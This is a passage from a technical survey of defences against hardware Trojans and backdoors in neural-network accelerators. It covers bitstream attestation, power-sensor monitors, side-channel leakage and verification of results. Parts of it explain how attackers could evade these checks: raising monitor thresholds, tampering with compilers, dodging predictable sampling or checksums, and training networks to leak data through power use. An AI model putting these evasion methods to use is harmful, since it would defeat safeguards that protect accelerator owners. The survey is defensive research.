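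The verifier also has to account for every other place where the device could store data, including the chip's embedded memory blocks. This is a serious problem for AI accelerators, which usually need external memory for their weights. Each FPGA in Amazon's F1 service has 64 gigabytes of external memory, hundreds of times the size of its configuration. The verifier would have to disconnect that memory during the check, or set a time limit too short for the device to use it. The no-room argument therefore works better for a small, self-contained FPGA than for an accelerator card.

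The internal port of a 7-series chip can transfer 32 bits per clock cycle at 100 MHz, so it could read the 3.86 MB configuration of the board used for FINN-Tro in about 10 milliseconds. Computing the MAC and communicating with the verifier would take more time. In *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, Usama, Aman and Sikdar nevertheless consider SACHa and other hash-based schemes too slow and too demanding for small devices.

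### Bits that change during normal use

A readback also captures the data the circuit is processing. The contents of flip-flops change from one clock cycle to the next, and some LUTs and memory blocks store data instead of fixed truth tables. If the hash included this data, an untouched device would fail the check almost every time. AMD's design software can therefore produce, along with the bitstream, a mask file that lists the locations to leave out of the comparison. Webb's checker also ignored flip-flop contents.

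The mask excludes some state from the check, and how much this matters depends on the Trojan. FINN-Tro's count is in flip-flops, so a readback would ignore its current value but still show the logic that advances the count and changes the logits. The exclusion matters more for the Trojan in the AMD accelerator. If the replacement weights were in a memory that changes during normal use, a readback would leave them out, as it does the genuine weights in the buffer. A verifier could reduce the problem by stopping the accelerator and filling its memories with known values before the check.

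Encryption disables readback on UltraScale+ chips, as it does on the 7-series, so GRACIDIT used unencrypted bitstreams. The owner of such a chip may have to choose between keeping the design secret and being able to read it back.

Usama and colleagues test how the circuit behaves instead of reading the memory. A verifier specifies a starting state and a sequence of inputs, and a protected part of the FPGA runs them and reports the resulting states, signals and timing. The expected answers depend on what the circuit should do, so they remain valid when the design software places the gates differently. Usama and colleagues argue that the verifier needs only a modest number of challenges, because the design defines a limited set of states and transitions. But a Trojan adds states and transitions that are not in the design, so a challenge drawn from the design would probably miss a Trojan that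 waits for a billion inferences or a secret patch. The scheme also assumes that the first configuration was clean.

### When the expected value includes the Trojan

A successful attestation shows that the loaded configuration matches the expected one. To conclude that the device is free of Trojans, the owner also needs to know that the expected configuration was clean, which the protocol does not test. Attestation therefore detects changes made after the expected value was recorded but misses any Trojan that was already present.

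| Change | When it happens | Result of attesting the bitstream |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the bitstream on a delivered product | After recording | Detected |
| An attacker loads replacement weights into the AMD accelerator through a new bitstream | After recording | Detected |
| A supplier includes the empty weight-swapping circuit in the AMD accelerator | Before recording | Passes |
| A tampered compiler adds FINN-Tro | Before recording | Passes |
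| A supplier delivers PWNN, which disturbs neighbouring circuits | Before recording | Passes |

Attestation offers a real benefit in the first two rows. If working, it would have exposed the attack that Warnecke and colleagues carried out, unless the attacker got the new bitstream approved as a legitimate update or found a way to load the weights without changing the bitstream.

Commercial products have the same limit. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes Altera FPGAs that sign measurements of their bitstreams, which a verifier compares with values from Altera's design software, Quartus. Microchip's *Design Integrity With PolarFire® FPGAs* describes hashes that the design tools create when they generate and program a design, and that the device stores for later checks. In either system, an attacker who controls the design software can infect the bitstream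 before the software computes its hash, so the expected value matches the infected file.

### Making the expected value trustworthy

One safeguard is a reproducible build, in which anyone with the same source code can generate the same bitstream. Several organisations build the accelerator separately and publish the hashes of their bitstreams. If one of them has a tampered copy of the design software, its hash will differ from the others. The builders must use the same software version and settings, fix any random choices in placement, and leave out details such as the build date, because a single different bit changes the hash.

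The benefit of reproducible builds depends on how independent the builders are. Suppose each of three builders' computers has a one-in-100 chance of carrying the same malicious change. If those chances are independent, all three would be infected in one case in a million. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the vendor's official release is infected, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, and adding more builders who use that release doesn't reduce it further. A reproducible build can expose a tampered copy of FINN, but not a Trojan that AMD's design software adds to every builder's output.

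Independent compilation removes that shared weakness by using different design software. Two different tools will place and route the same circuit differently, so the hashes of their bitstreams won't match even if neither tool is compromised. Someone has to convert both bitstreams into netlists and prove that they compute the same function. This is realistic for the small iCE40, but the public maps of AMD's newer chips are too incomplete for it, and the proof would still have to cover an entire accelerator.

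Publishing the design lets outsiders look for a Trojan in the source code, but does not show that the bitstream came from that code. FINN, for example, is open source, and the FINN-Tro attack works by altering the victim's copy. An open design needs a reproducible build to show that the file on the device came from the published source. The supplier also has to give up the secrecy that ShEF's encryption protects. A supplier unwilling to publish its source code could let an auditor build from it confidentially and publish the hash, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

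Ahmed and colleagues caught the Malicious LUT Trojan by checking a proof about the finished bitstream, so their method needs no second build. Like independent compilation, it depends on a decoded format.

Attestation is still needed alongside these measures, because a published, verified hash helps the owner of a remote FPGA only if the device can show that it loaded the corresponding file. Attestation also lets one thorough inspection cover many devices. If a manufacturer installs the same accelerator in 10,000 cars, experts can spend months on one bitstream, and each car can then confirm in a fraction of a second that it runs that exact file. Every design update would require a new inspection, so this works best for accelerators that rarely change. A layer-by-layer accelerator suits this approach because its owner can install a new network without changing the bitstream.

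### Chips with a fixed circuit

An ASIC has no configuration file for its circuit that could be hashed, so its attestation report can cover only the chip's identity, firmware and settings. Data-centre GPUs that support confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100, sign such reports with a key unique to each chip. A verifier can then detect a counterfeit GPU, outdated firmware or a disabled security feature.

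A foundry that adds a Trojan to such a chip does not have to forge anything, because the altered chip receives a genuine key, runs the genuine firmware, and produces the same report as a clean one. HAMLOCK's two circuits could change the logits without affecting any measurement. The owner could still detect the retuning of the neurons by comparing the model's hash with the original's, but should compute the model's hash on a trusted computer, because an altered accelerator could report the expected value for any model.

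Research on protecting GPUs mostly addresses a different attacker. Zhao and colleagues describe Graviton, which changes the GPU's hardware to keep a malicious driver away from sensitive resources, and HIX, which moves the driver into a protected area of the main processor. Shen and colleagues describe StrongBox, which works with existing Arm GPUs. These systems protect a customer's work from other software on the machine, but they depend on the GPU computing correctly.

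HETEE, which both papers also discuss, puts ordinary GPUs and other accelerators in a tamper-resistant chassis with a security controller. Shen and colleagues object that maintenance staff can open the chassis without setting off its protections, so a dishonest cloud provider could tamper with the hardware. Even a perfectly sealed chassis would not protect against Trojans already in the chips when they were installed. Findings from 2025 and 2026 show that attackers can forge some attestation reports, so even a report on identity and firmware is reliable only if its signing key stays secret.

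FPGAs are also fixed silicon, and ShEF assumes that the manufacturer and supply chain are honest. But attestation covers much more of an accelerator on an FPGA than on an ASIC. On an FPGA, the measured bitstream includes the multipliers' connections, the weight loader and the logic that produces the logits. To tamper with these through the blank chip, a foundry would have to act before knowing which accelerator the customer would load or where its parts would be. On an ASIC, the foundry has the accelerator's complete layout, and only examining the silicon could show that the finished chip matches it.

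## Watching an accelerator's power use while it runs

Attestation cannot reveal logic that a foundry has added to a chip, but that logic draws current whenever it switches, which slightly lowers the voltage nearby. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Meyers (2026) measured such voltage changes inside FPGAs running neural networks and used the measurements both to attack accelerators and to monitor them.

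### Measuring voltage with a race

Logic gates slow down when their supply voltage falls. An on-chip sensor sends a clock edge, a change from 0 to 1, down a long path with flip-flops attached along it. At the next clock tick, the flip-flops record how far the edge has travelled, and the number of 1s is the reading. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 5 nanoseconds and the edge passes a flip-flop every 20 picoseconds. If a burst of switching slows the gates by 1%, the edge falls about 50 picoseconds behind and reaches two or three fewer flip-flops.

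One common sensor, the time-to-digital converter, builds this path from carry chains, the fast wiring that FPGAs use for addition. Meyers's monitors use routing delay sensors, which rely on ordinary wires of slightly different lengths. These sensors need no special placement, and more of their bits change when the voltage changes. Both types need calibration, because an edge that has already passed every flip-flop gives the same reading at any voltage. An adjustable delay at the start of the path keeps the edge among the flip-flops when they take their reading.

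A trace is the series of readings from one inference. The voltage drops visibly when an inference begins, and in Meyers's small digit classifier the first layer caused the largest dip. FINN accelerators can reuse one hardware unit for several neurons in turn, which FINN calls folding, and this produces a repeating pattern in the trace. The data also affect the trace, because gates draw most of their current when their values change. FINN accelerators keep their internal values between images, so each trace depends partly on the previous image, and PWNN exploited this by alternating two images.

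Each power reading combines the activity of many circuits. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) derives equations for how the correlation between power and a single computation weakens as more multiply-accumulate units run in parallel, and validates them on an FPGA. In the simplest case, where every unit contributes an equal and independent amount, the correlation falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of units, so one unit among 64 would have an eighth of the correlation it has alone.

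### A monitor for unusual inputs

Meyers's first monitor checks for inputs unlike the network's training data, such as a photograph of a shirt sent to a digit classifier. It reduces each power trace to a number, such as the lowest reading or the total, and compares that number with a threshold learned from ordinary images. One network needed nine thresholds for different parts of the trace. The monitor can flag an input before the inference ends.

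Meyers tested the method on a ZCU104 board with three FINN accelerators that used one-bit weights and activations. The thresholds accepted 95% of ordinary images. The table shows how many unusual images also passed.

| Network trained on | Most often missed | Least often missed, apart from noise | Random noise missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Corrupted digits, 67% | Photographs, 13% | 0% |
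| Traffic signs | House numbers, 59% | Photographs, 13% | 0% |
| Small photographs | Traffic signs, 78% | Other photographs, 50% | 0% |

By this measure, the monitor did better than five established software detectors in ten of twelve tests. But it flagged one in 20 ordinary images, which would mean 90 false alarms a minute for a camera sending 30 images a second. A stop sign with a small patch probably resembles the corrupted digits more than it resembles noise, so the monitor might miss it most of the time.

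The logic that compares readings with a threshold uses only 60 LUTs, but the sensors use another 2,136. Together they drew 0.29 watts, compared with 0.93 watts for the accelerator itself. That is too much power for the overhead to be called minimal, as Meyers describes it, although the added area is small.

### A monitor for faults

The second monitor checks for flipped weight bits and for neurons whose outputs are stuck at 0 or 1. It divides each trace into short windows, adds up the readings in each, and compares each sum with a threshold learned for that window. Each comparison counts as a weighted vote. The monitor can combine votes from several inferences to reduce false alarms. In Meyers's example, a single inference catches 95% of faults but also raises an alarm on 36% of clean traces. If errors on successive inferences are independent, requiring at least nine alarms in 11 inferences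 reduces the false alarm rate to about 0.3% and still catches 98% of faults.

This table gives the number of inferences the monitor needed to detect more than 99% of faults with no false alarms in the tests.

| Network and board | 1% of weights flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | Stuck neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected digit classifier, PYNQ-Z2 | 43 | 17 | 3 | 15–55 |
| Convolutional digit classifier, PYNQ-Z2 | 30 | 10 | 7 | 3–5 |
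| Traffic-sign classifier, ZCU104 | Not detected in acceptable time | 11 | 5 | 3 |

Even the longest of these runs would take less than two seconds at 30 images a second. The monitor also recognised stuck neurons, although the only faults in its training data were flipped weights, so it can generalise to some faults it was not trained on.

Meyers's test produced no false alarms, but it was too small to rule out frequent ones. Its 10,000 clean traces make about 230 separate groups of 43. That result is still compatible with false alarms in about 1.3% of groups, or one every two minutes at 30 images a second.

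Meyers tested neither monitor against a hardware Trojan, and the injected faults were much larger than a careful attacker would cause. The fully connected network has about 334,000 weights, so flipping 1% of them changes about 3,300, while the weight-swapping Trojan in the AMD accelerator needed to replace only 30. Every trace labelled faulty also contained an injected fault, whereas a Trojan may be inactive in nearly every trace.

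Meyers also used traces to identify which network an accelerator was running, by sending inputs chosen to make the networks' power use differ. The method was right every time, across several devices and temperatures. It could reveal that one network had been entirely replaced with another, but two versions of a network that differ in only 30 weights would be much harder to tell apart.

*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) describes UniGuard, a monitor for Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator. The researchers trained it on labelled traces of normal use and of three attacks, including model backdoors. UniGuard correctly classified 97.4% of normal traces and 94.1% of backdoor traces, but its accuracy on backdoor traces fell to 83.1% for a 3×3-pixel patch that was not in its training data. HAMLOCK also uses a patch of that size, but UniGuard was tested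 on ordinary model backdoors running on unaltered hardware.

UniGuard's accuracy fell to between 41% and 48% when Yan and colleagues moved the sensor to three other places on the chip. Adding some traces from each position to the training data raised it to between 70% and 91%. An owner who rebuilds an accelerator may therefore have to retrain its monitor.

### Looking for Trojans, and the need for clean traces

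Ahmed and colleagues cite *ML-Based Hardware Trojan Detection in AI Accelerators via Power Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), by Baltagi and colleagues, but did not run a detector of this kind on FINN-Tro. Whether such a detector needs a golden reference depends on how its designers train it.

*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled traces from circuits with no Trojan, a dormant Trojan and an active one. The classifier can recognise dormant Trojans only above a certain size. In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe trained a network to reproduce clean traces from an AES encryption circuit and flagged any trace it reproduced badly. Training required traces known to be clean, but no examples of the Trojan. Their Trojan was also easy to spot because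 it contained a ring oscillator, which draws a lot of power.

Clean traces normally come from a device that someone already trusts. An FPGA owner could load a clean build and a suspect build onto the same chip, which would remove the differences between chips. But an owner who had a clean build could use it instead of testing the suspect one. The two builds would also differ in layout, and layout differences probably affected FINN-Tro's power estimates more than the Trojan did.

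*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, by Wang, Panoff and colleagues, proposes electromagnetic sensors that need no clean reference. A power monitor could also be trained on measurements from the suspect device itself. If the Trojan were dormant during training, the monitor's baseline would include the dormant circuit, but the monitor might still detect the Trojan when it activated. If the Trojan were already active, the baseline would include its activity as normal.

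### How many traces a small Trojan requires

Averaging *n* traces reduces independent noise by a factor of √*n*. If a Trojan changes the power by *d* and the noise in each trace is *s*, the change stands *k* times above the remaining noise when

n = (ks/d)².

Suppose a Trojan changes the power by 0.01%, about the overhead HAMLOCK claims for its largest accelerator, and the noise in each trace is 1%. Detecting the change at three sigma, where it is three times the noise left after averaging, takes (3 × 1/0.01)² = 90,000 traces. At one trace per image, a camera sending 30 images a second would take 50 minutes to supply them. Detecting a 1% change would take only nine traces.

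The figure of 90,000 traces is optimistic. It assumes the tester knows the clean power exactly. If the tester has to measure a clean device with the same noise, they need 180,000 traces from each device. Even with a perfect reference, an alarm set at three sigma would catch this Trojan only half the time, because noise is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. Catching it 98% of the time would take 250,000 traces, enough to make the Trojan's effect five sigma.

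Examining only part of each trace can make a Trojan easier to detect. If all the Trojan's switching falls within one-hundredth of the trace, its effect there is 100 times larger, at 1%, while independent noise in the shorter window is only about ten times larger, at 10%. Reaching three sigma then takes 900 traces. But the tester has to know which window to examine, because searching all 100 creates 100 opportunities for a false alarm from noise.

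None of these calculations allows for drift. If a warmer chip or a change in the supply voltage shifts the average power by 0.05%, the shift is five times the Trojan's effect, and averaging more traces won't remove it. The tester could cancel slow drift by switching the Trojan on and off in quick succession, but would have to know the trigger. Alternating between a suspect chip and a clean one doesn't require the trigger, but it introduces manufacturing differences. By Lyu and Mishra's figures, those differences and noise together are hundreds of times larger than this Trojan's effect.

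### Dormant circuits and single shots

A dormant payload hardly switches, so it adds little to the power use beyond what its transistors leak whenever they are powered. The trigger has to stay active, but it can do so with little switching. For example, a binary counter that advances once per inference changes two bits on average each time, however long it is. FINN-Tro switches more than its counter alone would, because it collects all the logits for every image even while it is dormant.

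An active Trojan's effect on power depends partly on where in the computation it acts. The Trojan in the AMD accelerator replaces weights before the multiplications, so the changed values affect later arithmetic every time the target network runs, which gives a monitor many traces to average. HAMLOCK and FINN-Tro change the logits at the end, when little computation remains to be affected.

A payload that fires once affects only one power trace. With the figures above, its effect would be one-hundredth of the noise, and averaging that trace with thousands of inactive ones would dilute it further. Even a correct alarm could come too late to stop an attack on a single stop sign. A payload that fires on every fifth inference shifts the average a fifth as much as one that fires every time, so three-sigma detection takes 25 times as many traces, or 2.25 million, unless the tester guesses the period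 and groups the traces accordingly.

### The same signal can leak secrets

The data-dependent changes in power use that help a monitor also help an attacker. Meyers trained classifiers on traces from one PYNQ-Z1 board and used them to attack another, recovering the folding settings with 98% to 100% accuracy across 26 combinations of network and folding. Recovering the folding first let an attacker identify the number of neurons correctly every time, compared with 44% of the time when folding was ignored. Other attacks in the thesis reconstructed images and sounds from a single trace, and a recogniser correctly identified up to 96% of the reconstructions.

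An attacker can also deliberately make an accelerator leak information. Earlier hardware Trojans did this with an added circuit that encoded a secret as fluctuations in the supply voltage. Meyers achieved a similar effect without adding circuitry, by training a network so that each class of answer produced a more distinctive pattern of power use. This improved recovery of the network's answers from its power traces by up to 33%.

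Such a network can still produce correct results, so checking them would reveal nothing, and an inspector would find no added logic in the netlist or the silicon. As with HAMLOCK, comparing the weights with a trusted original would expose the change, but a buyer may not have one. A power monitor would include the leaky behaviour in its baseline of normal power use.

Training can also reduce leakage. Meyers's countermeasure lowered the success of attacks that reconstruct inputs, by about 43% according to one part of the thesis and 66% according to another. But a network whose power use depends less on its data would probably also be harder to monitor, so an owner may have to choose between privacy and monitoring.

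### Who reads the sensors

The sensors consist of ordinary FPGA logic, so anyone who can place a circuit on the chip can build one. *Remote Attacks on FPGA*, another Karlsruhe thesis, shows that such readings are enough to extract secret keys, even from other chips on the same power supply. Raw traces from a monitor therefore need the same protection as the data the accelerator processes. Meyers's detectors can run on the FPGA and output only a flag. Yan and colleagues sent traces over a network to a separate computer for analysis, which exposes more data to eavesdroppers.

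An owner also has to trust the monitor. Meyers's fault detector keeps its thresholds in rewritable memory so that the owner can adjust them without rebuilding the circuit. An intruder with access to that memory could set the alarm threshold so high that the flag never appeared. A tampered compiler could disconnect the flag or miscalibrate the sensor, and a foundry could do the same to a monitor in an ASIC. Yan and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to evade UniGuard but could change only the input image, not the monitor. That attempt failed after 65,536 queries.

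A monitor inside the accelerator is most useful against someone who could not alter the monitor itself, such as a supplier of one block in a chip that the owner otherwise controls. A malicious foundry or compiler could alter it, so against those the owner would do better to measure from outside, with a probe on the power supply or a sensor in a separate, trusted chip. The signal is weaker there because capacitors in the package and on the circuit board smooth out fast changes in current. If the Trojan's signal falls by half while the noise stays the same, detection takes 360,000 traces instead of 90,000.

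## Checking an untrusted accelerator's results

An owner who mainly needs correct answers can leave the accelerator's circuit unexamined and check its results on a processor they trust. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed doing this with two chips, a fast one made by an advanced but untrusted foundry and a slow one made by an older, trusted foundry to check it. The check has to take much less computation than the original task, because the fast chip would be pointless if the slow one had to repeat all its work. Such a check has existed since 1977 for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

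### Freivalds' test

Suppose an accelerator multiplies matrices A and B and returns C. To test whether AB = C, the checker draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes only three matrix-vector multiplications, so the checker never has to compute AB.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (2, 3),

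Br = (28, 38), A(Br) = (104, 236), Cr = (104, 239).

The second entries differ, so the checker rejects C. The error contributes 1 × r₂ to that entry, so the checker would have missed it only if r₂ were 0.

The test normally uses a finite field, such as the integers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. If *p* is 101, r₂ is 0 one time in 101. More generally, if C is wrong, D = C − AB has at least one nonzero entry. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this nonzero entry makes the corresponding entry of Dr zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where S is the set from which the checker draws each entry of r. Repeating the test *k* times reduces this bound to 1/|S|^*k*, and a correct product always passes.

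The limit holds even for errors chosen by an attacker, provided the accelerator returns C before it can obtain r. If it already had r = (2, 3), it could add 3 to one entry of a row and subtract 2 from the next, and the two changes would cancel.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) notes that the test takes 3*n*² multiplications for *n*-by-*n* matrices. For *n* = 4,096 that is about 50 million, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes 69 billion, about 1,365 times as many.

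### Slalom and the work left to the trusted processor

In Slalom, the trusted processor is an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The enclave sends each linear layer to an untrusted GPU and checks the result. It performs the non-linear steps itself, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, because they are much harder to check efficiently. These steps made up about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG-16.

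The test saves no work on a fully connected layer when the input is a single image, because the layer multiplies just one vector x by the weights W, and a random projection of W takes as many multiplications as computing the answer. Slalom avoids this by drawing a secret vector s and computing Ws in advance, since the weights don't change between images. When the GPU returns y, the enclave compares y·s with x·(Ws). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the comparison takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

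The enclave must compute Ws from the true weights. If it uses a file that an attacker has altered, the check will accept the altered network's results. Once the enclave has computed Ws, it no longer needs the weights, which reduced the memory for VGG-16 from 550 to 36 megabytes.

Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer, with about a million possible values for each random entry. For one image passing through a 50-layer network, the chance that a wrong result from the GPU would be accepted was less than one in 22 billion. This bound grows in proportion to the number of checks that use the same secret s. A camera sending 30 images a second through 50 layers would need 1,500 layer checks a second. After a year with the same secret, the bound on the chance that any error had gone undetected would be about 4%. Drawing a new secret every day would keep each day's bound near 0.01%.

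Slalom processed VGG-16 images up to 20.3 times as fast as the enclave could alone. It was 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast for MobileNet, a network designed to do little arithmetic per layer. But the unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even Slalom's best result was less than half the GPU's speed.

### Why rounding complicates the test

Freivalds' test requires exact equality, but neural network computations involve rounding. Slalom therefore multiplies weights and inputs by 2^8, rounds them to integers, and checks the products modulo 2^24 − 3, which reduces accuracy by less than 0.5%. The modulus has to exceed every value in the computation. Otherwise, two different results could have the same remainder, and the accelerator could substitute one for the other.

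Accelerators that use 8-bit integers compute exact sums, but they normally round each layer's sums back to 8 bits before the next layer. The rounded output is no longer a matrix product, so the trusted processor needs the unrounded sums to check the layer. In a dataflow design these sums never leave the chip, so the owner would have to ask for a different accelerator. Sending the sums to the trusted processor also creates a lot of traffic. Slalom moved more than 50 megabytes per image for VGG-16, or at least 1.5 gigabytes a second at 30 images a second.

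On floating-point hardware, the checker has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calibrated the tolerance for five language models and had no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix products. This shows that honest hardware passes, but the check's security depends on how much a dishonest chip can change without exceeding the tolerance.

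### Which Trojans such a check would expose

Tramèr and Boneh measured Slalom's speed but did not test it against a hardware Trojan. The table below is therefore derived from the algebra alone, assuming that a trusted processor checks every linear layer exactly and picks the final answer itself.

| What happens | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The Trojan in the AMD accelerator replaces weights | Detected on any image where the new weights change a sum |
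| HAMLOCK raises a logit when it sees the patch | Detected when it first fires |
| FINN-Tro alters logits after a set number of inferences | Detected at the first altered inference |
| A wrong key causes errors in one neuron's arithmetic | Detected at the first error |
| A Trojan leaks images or weights but computes correctly | Not detected |
| PWNN disturbs a neighbouring circuit | Not detected by checking PWNN's own results |
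| The approved model already contains a backdoor | Not detected |

In the first case, suppose the Trojan changes the weights from W to W + Δ. The layer's output then changes by xΔ, and the check misses the error only if xΔ·s happens to be zero. Like the comparison of logits described earlier, this check works without the attacker's patch, but it is more sensitive because it detects changes that later rounding would erase.

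In a HAMLOCK attack, the trusted processor would detect the altered logit before the car acted on it, which matters when the car is approaching a stop sign. The processor could then recompute that layer itself. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the car could still trigger errors repeatedly and force it to rely on the slow trusted processor.

### Verifiable ASICs

Zebra, a system built by Wahby and colleagues, checks a whole computation rather than one multiplication at a time. It uses an interactive proof. The fast chip returns an answer, and the slow chip then sends random challenges that reduce a claim about the last layer's values to a claim about the layer before it, and so on until the claim concerns only the inputs, which the slow chip has. To be accepted, a false answer must pass every reduction. For a circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a 61-bit prime, the published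 formula puts the chance of that below 1 in 10^15.

Zebra needs a large technology gap between the trusted and untrusted chips because the fast, untrusted chip does much more computation than it would without the proof. Wahby and colleagues cite India, whose domestic factories were then 25 years behind and 100 million times worse in area multiplied by energy. They compared a trusted 350-nanometre process with an untrusted 7-nanometre one, using synthesis, simulation and a cost model rather than manufactured chips. Zebra outperformed direct computation on the trusted chip only when the gap exceeded about a decade and the circuit had tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. It was two to three times better on large number-theoretic transforms, which are used in cryptography and signal processing.

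Zebra is well suited to a neural network's matrix products but poorly suited to the comparisons and bitwise operations needed to round numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Wahby and colleagues did not test it on a neural network. Their slow chip also uses up precomputed random data. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day before a trusted party has to deliver another.

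The fast chip could also leak information. Wahby and colleagues assume that it can communicate only with its checker, and they suggest separate power supplies and shielding to enforce this. They acknowledge that eliminating hidden channels is a separate problem.

### Rerunning a random sample

Most existing accelerators do not output the sums that Freivalds' test needs, but their owners can instead rerun randomly chosen inferences in full on a trusted processor and compare the logits. This works well against frequent errors. If a FINN-Tro payload corrupts the logits on every fifth inference, it will take five random checks on average to find it. Random selection matters because a regular schedule can miss the payload entirely. For example, checking the 1,001st inference, the 2,001st and so on would never catch a payload that fires at multiples of five.

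Rare triggers are much harder to catch. If a Trojan fires on one input in a million, the chance that three million random checks all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%.

If a camera sends 30 images a second and one in 1,000 is rechecked, reaching three million checks would take about 3.2 years. By then the Trojan would have fired about 3,000 times. A targeted attack may need the Trojan to fire only once, on one stop sign, and this sampling rate would miss it 99.9% of the time.

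Freivalds' test is more likely to catch a wrong product than recomputing a sample of products with the same number of multiplications. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, testing every product takes about as many multiplications as fully recomputing one product in 1,365. If a single product were wrong, the test would almost certainly find it, while recomputation at that rate would miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

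A verifier can also sample parts of a single inference. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divided the language model Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is wrong, the sample has a 1.86% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same corruption, so the method is little help against a Trojan that activates only once.

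In Lim and Yong's scheme, the server must commit to all its intermediate results before anyone draws the sample. If it could predict the sample from its commitment, it could keep altering the result until the sample missed the bad chunk. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds. Likewise, an accelerator should not know which images its owner will recheck by rerunning inferences.

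### A second chip from another vendor

Running every inference on two vendors' accelerators could catch even a Trojan that activates only once, because the clean chip would give a different answer. A trusted processor only has to compare the outputs and respond to any mismatch, but identifying which chip is wrong requires recomputing the answer or running the inference on a third chip.

Using two accelerators requires at least twice as much hardware and energy, and the two chips must not contain the same Trojan. Wahby and colleagues warn that two foundries could collude, which is a realistic concern because they counted only 13 advanced foundries in the world. Honest foundries don't help if they manufacture the same infected design, or if a tampered compiler adds the same counter to both accelerators.

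The two vendors' chips also have to agree when neither contains a Trojan, so both should run the same quantized network with the same rounding rules. On floating-point chips, the comparison again needs a tolerance. It would still detect a payload that flips the answer by adding a large number to a logit, but it might miss a small change to the weights.

### Checksums and error-detecting codes

Engineers use algorithm-based fault tolerance, a form of redundancy that takes less computation, to catch accidental errors in matrix multiplication. They add a row to A that contains its column sums. The product then gains a row that should equal the column sums of C. In the earlier example, A's column sums are (4, 6), and multiplying them by B gives (62, 72). The correct C has the same column sums, but the altered one has (62, 73).

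For *n* = 4,096, a checksum row and a matching column add only about 0.05% to the multiplications. However, the method is Freivalds' test with every entry of r fixed at 1, so an attacker knows r in advance. An accelerator that returned 51 instead of 50 could also return 21 instead of 22 in the same column, and the column sums would still be correct. Checking the row sums as well would only force the attacker to balance four changes. The check also fails if it runs inside the accelerator and the Trojan changes the results afterward.

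*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) uses error-correcting codes to detect malicious instructions in a small general-purpose processor. The checker stores a few check bits for each instruction and compares them when the processor fetches it. The abstract reports 100% detection for two codes combined. One of them, with six check bits, missed about 1.6% of random substitutions when tested alone, which is close to the 1 in 64 rate at which six random bits match by chance. The tests used random changes, but an attacker who knows the code could deliberately choose an instruction whose check bits match.

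Codes become more useful against an attacker when the checker adds fresh randomness. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) does this to let a user check a language model running on someone else's server. Checking 100 randomly chosen outputs out of 4,096 would find a single wrong one only 2.4% of the time. Maverick encodes the outputs so that one error spreads to many places. If the error changes at least a fifth of the encoded values, a random combination of 100 of them misses it about once in a billion attempts.

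The part of the encoding that takes the most computation depends only on the public weights, so anyone can compute it once and others can verify it. This part contains no secret, whereas Merbaum and colleagues point out that Slalom's reused secret can leak over many queries. The user's computer still performs the non-linear steps, including attention, which relates words to one another. Using the server, a laptop and a desktop generated text with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B between 81 and 270 times as fast as they could locally, with almost no extra work for the server. But the local baseline was extremely slow because the model did not fit in either computer's memory. Users also need a lot of storage for the precomputed data.

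Maverick is designed to guard against a dishonest server. Its check should also catch wrong results from an honest server whose accelerator contains a Trojan, because the check depends only on the numbers the server returns.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Checking results with Slalom or Maverick requires the true weights, or data derived from them, which a company selling access to a private model will not disclose. The company can instead publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and send each answer with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. A Trojan in the machine that generates the proof can make the proof fail, but should not be able to produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. The user still has to check the proof on a processor they trust.

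Such proofs now require much less computation. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues put the overhead of existing systems at 100,000 times the original computation or more. Two systems from November 2026 reduce it to below 100 times for language models.

| System | Model | Proving cost relative to inference | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–50 times with its own engine, about 90 with a faster one | 19–40 s | 135–346 MiB |
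| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 72 times, or 94 under the heaviest load | 17–21 s | 18.8 MB |

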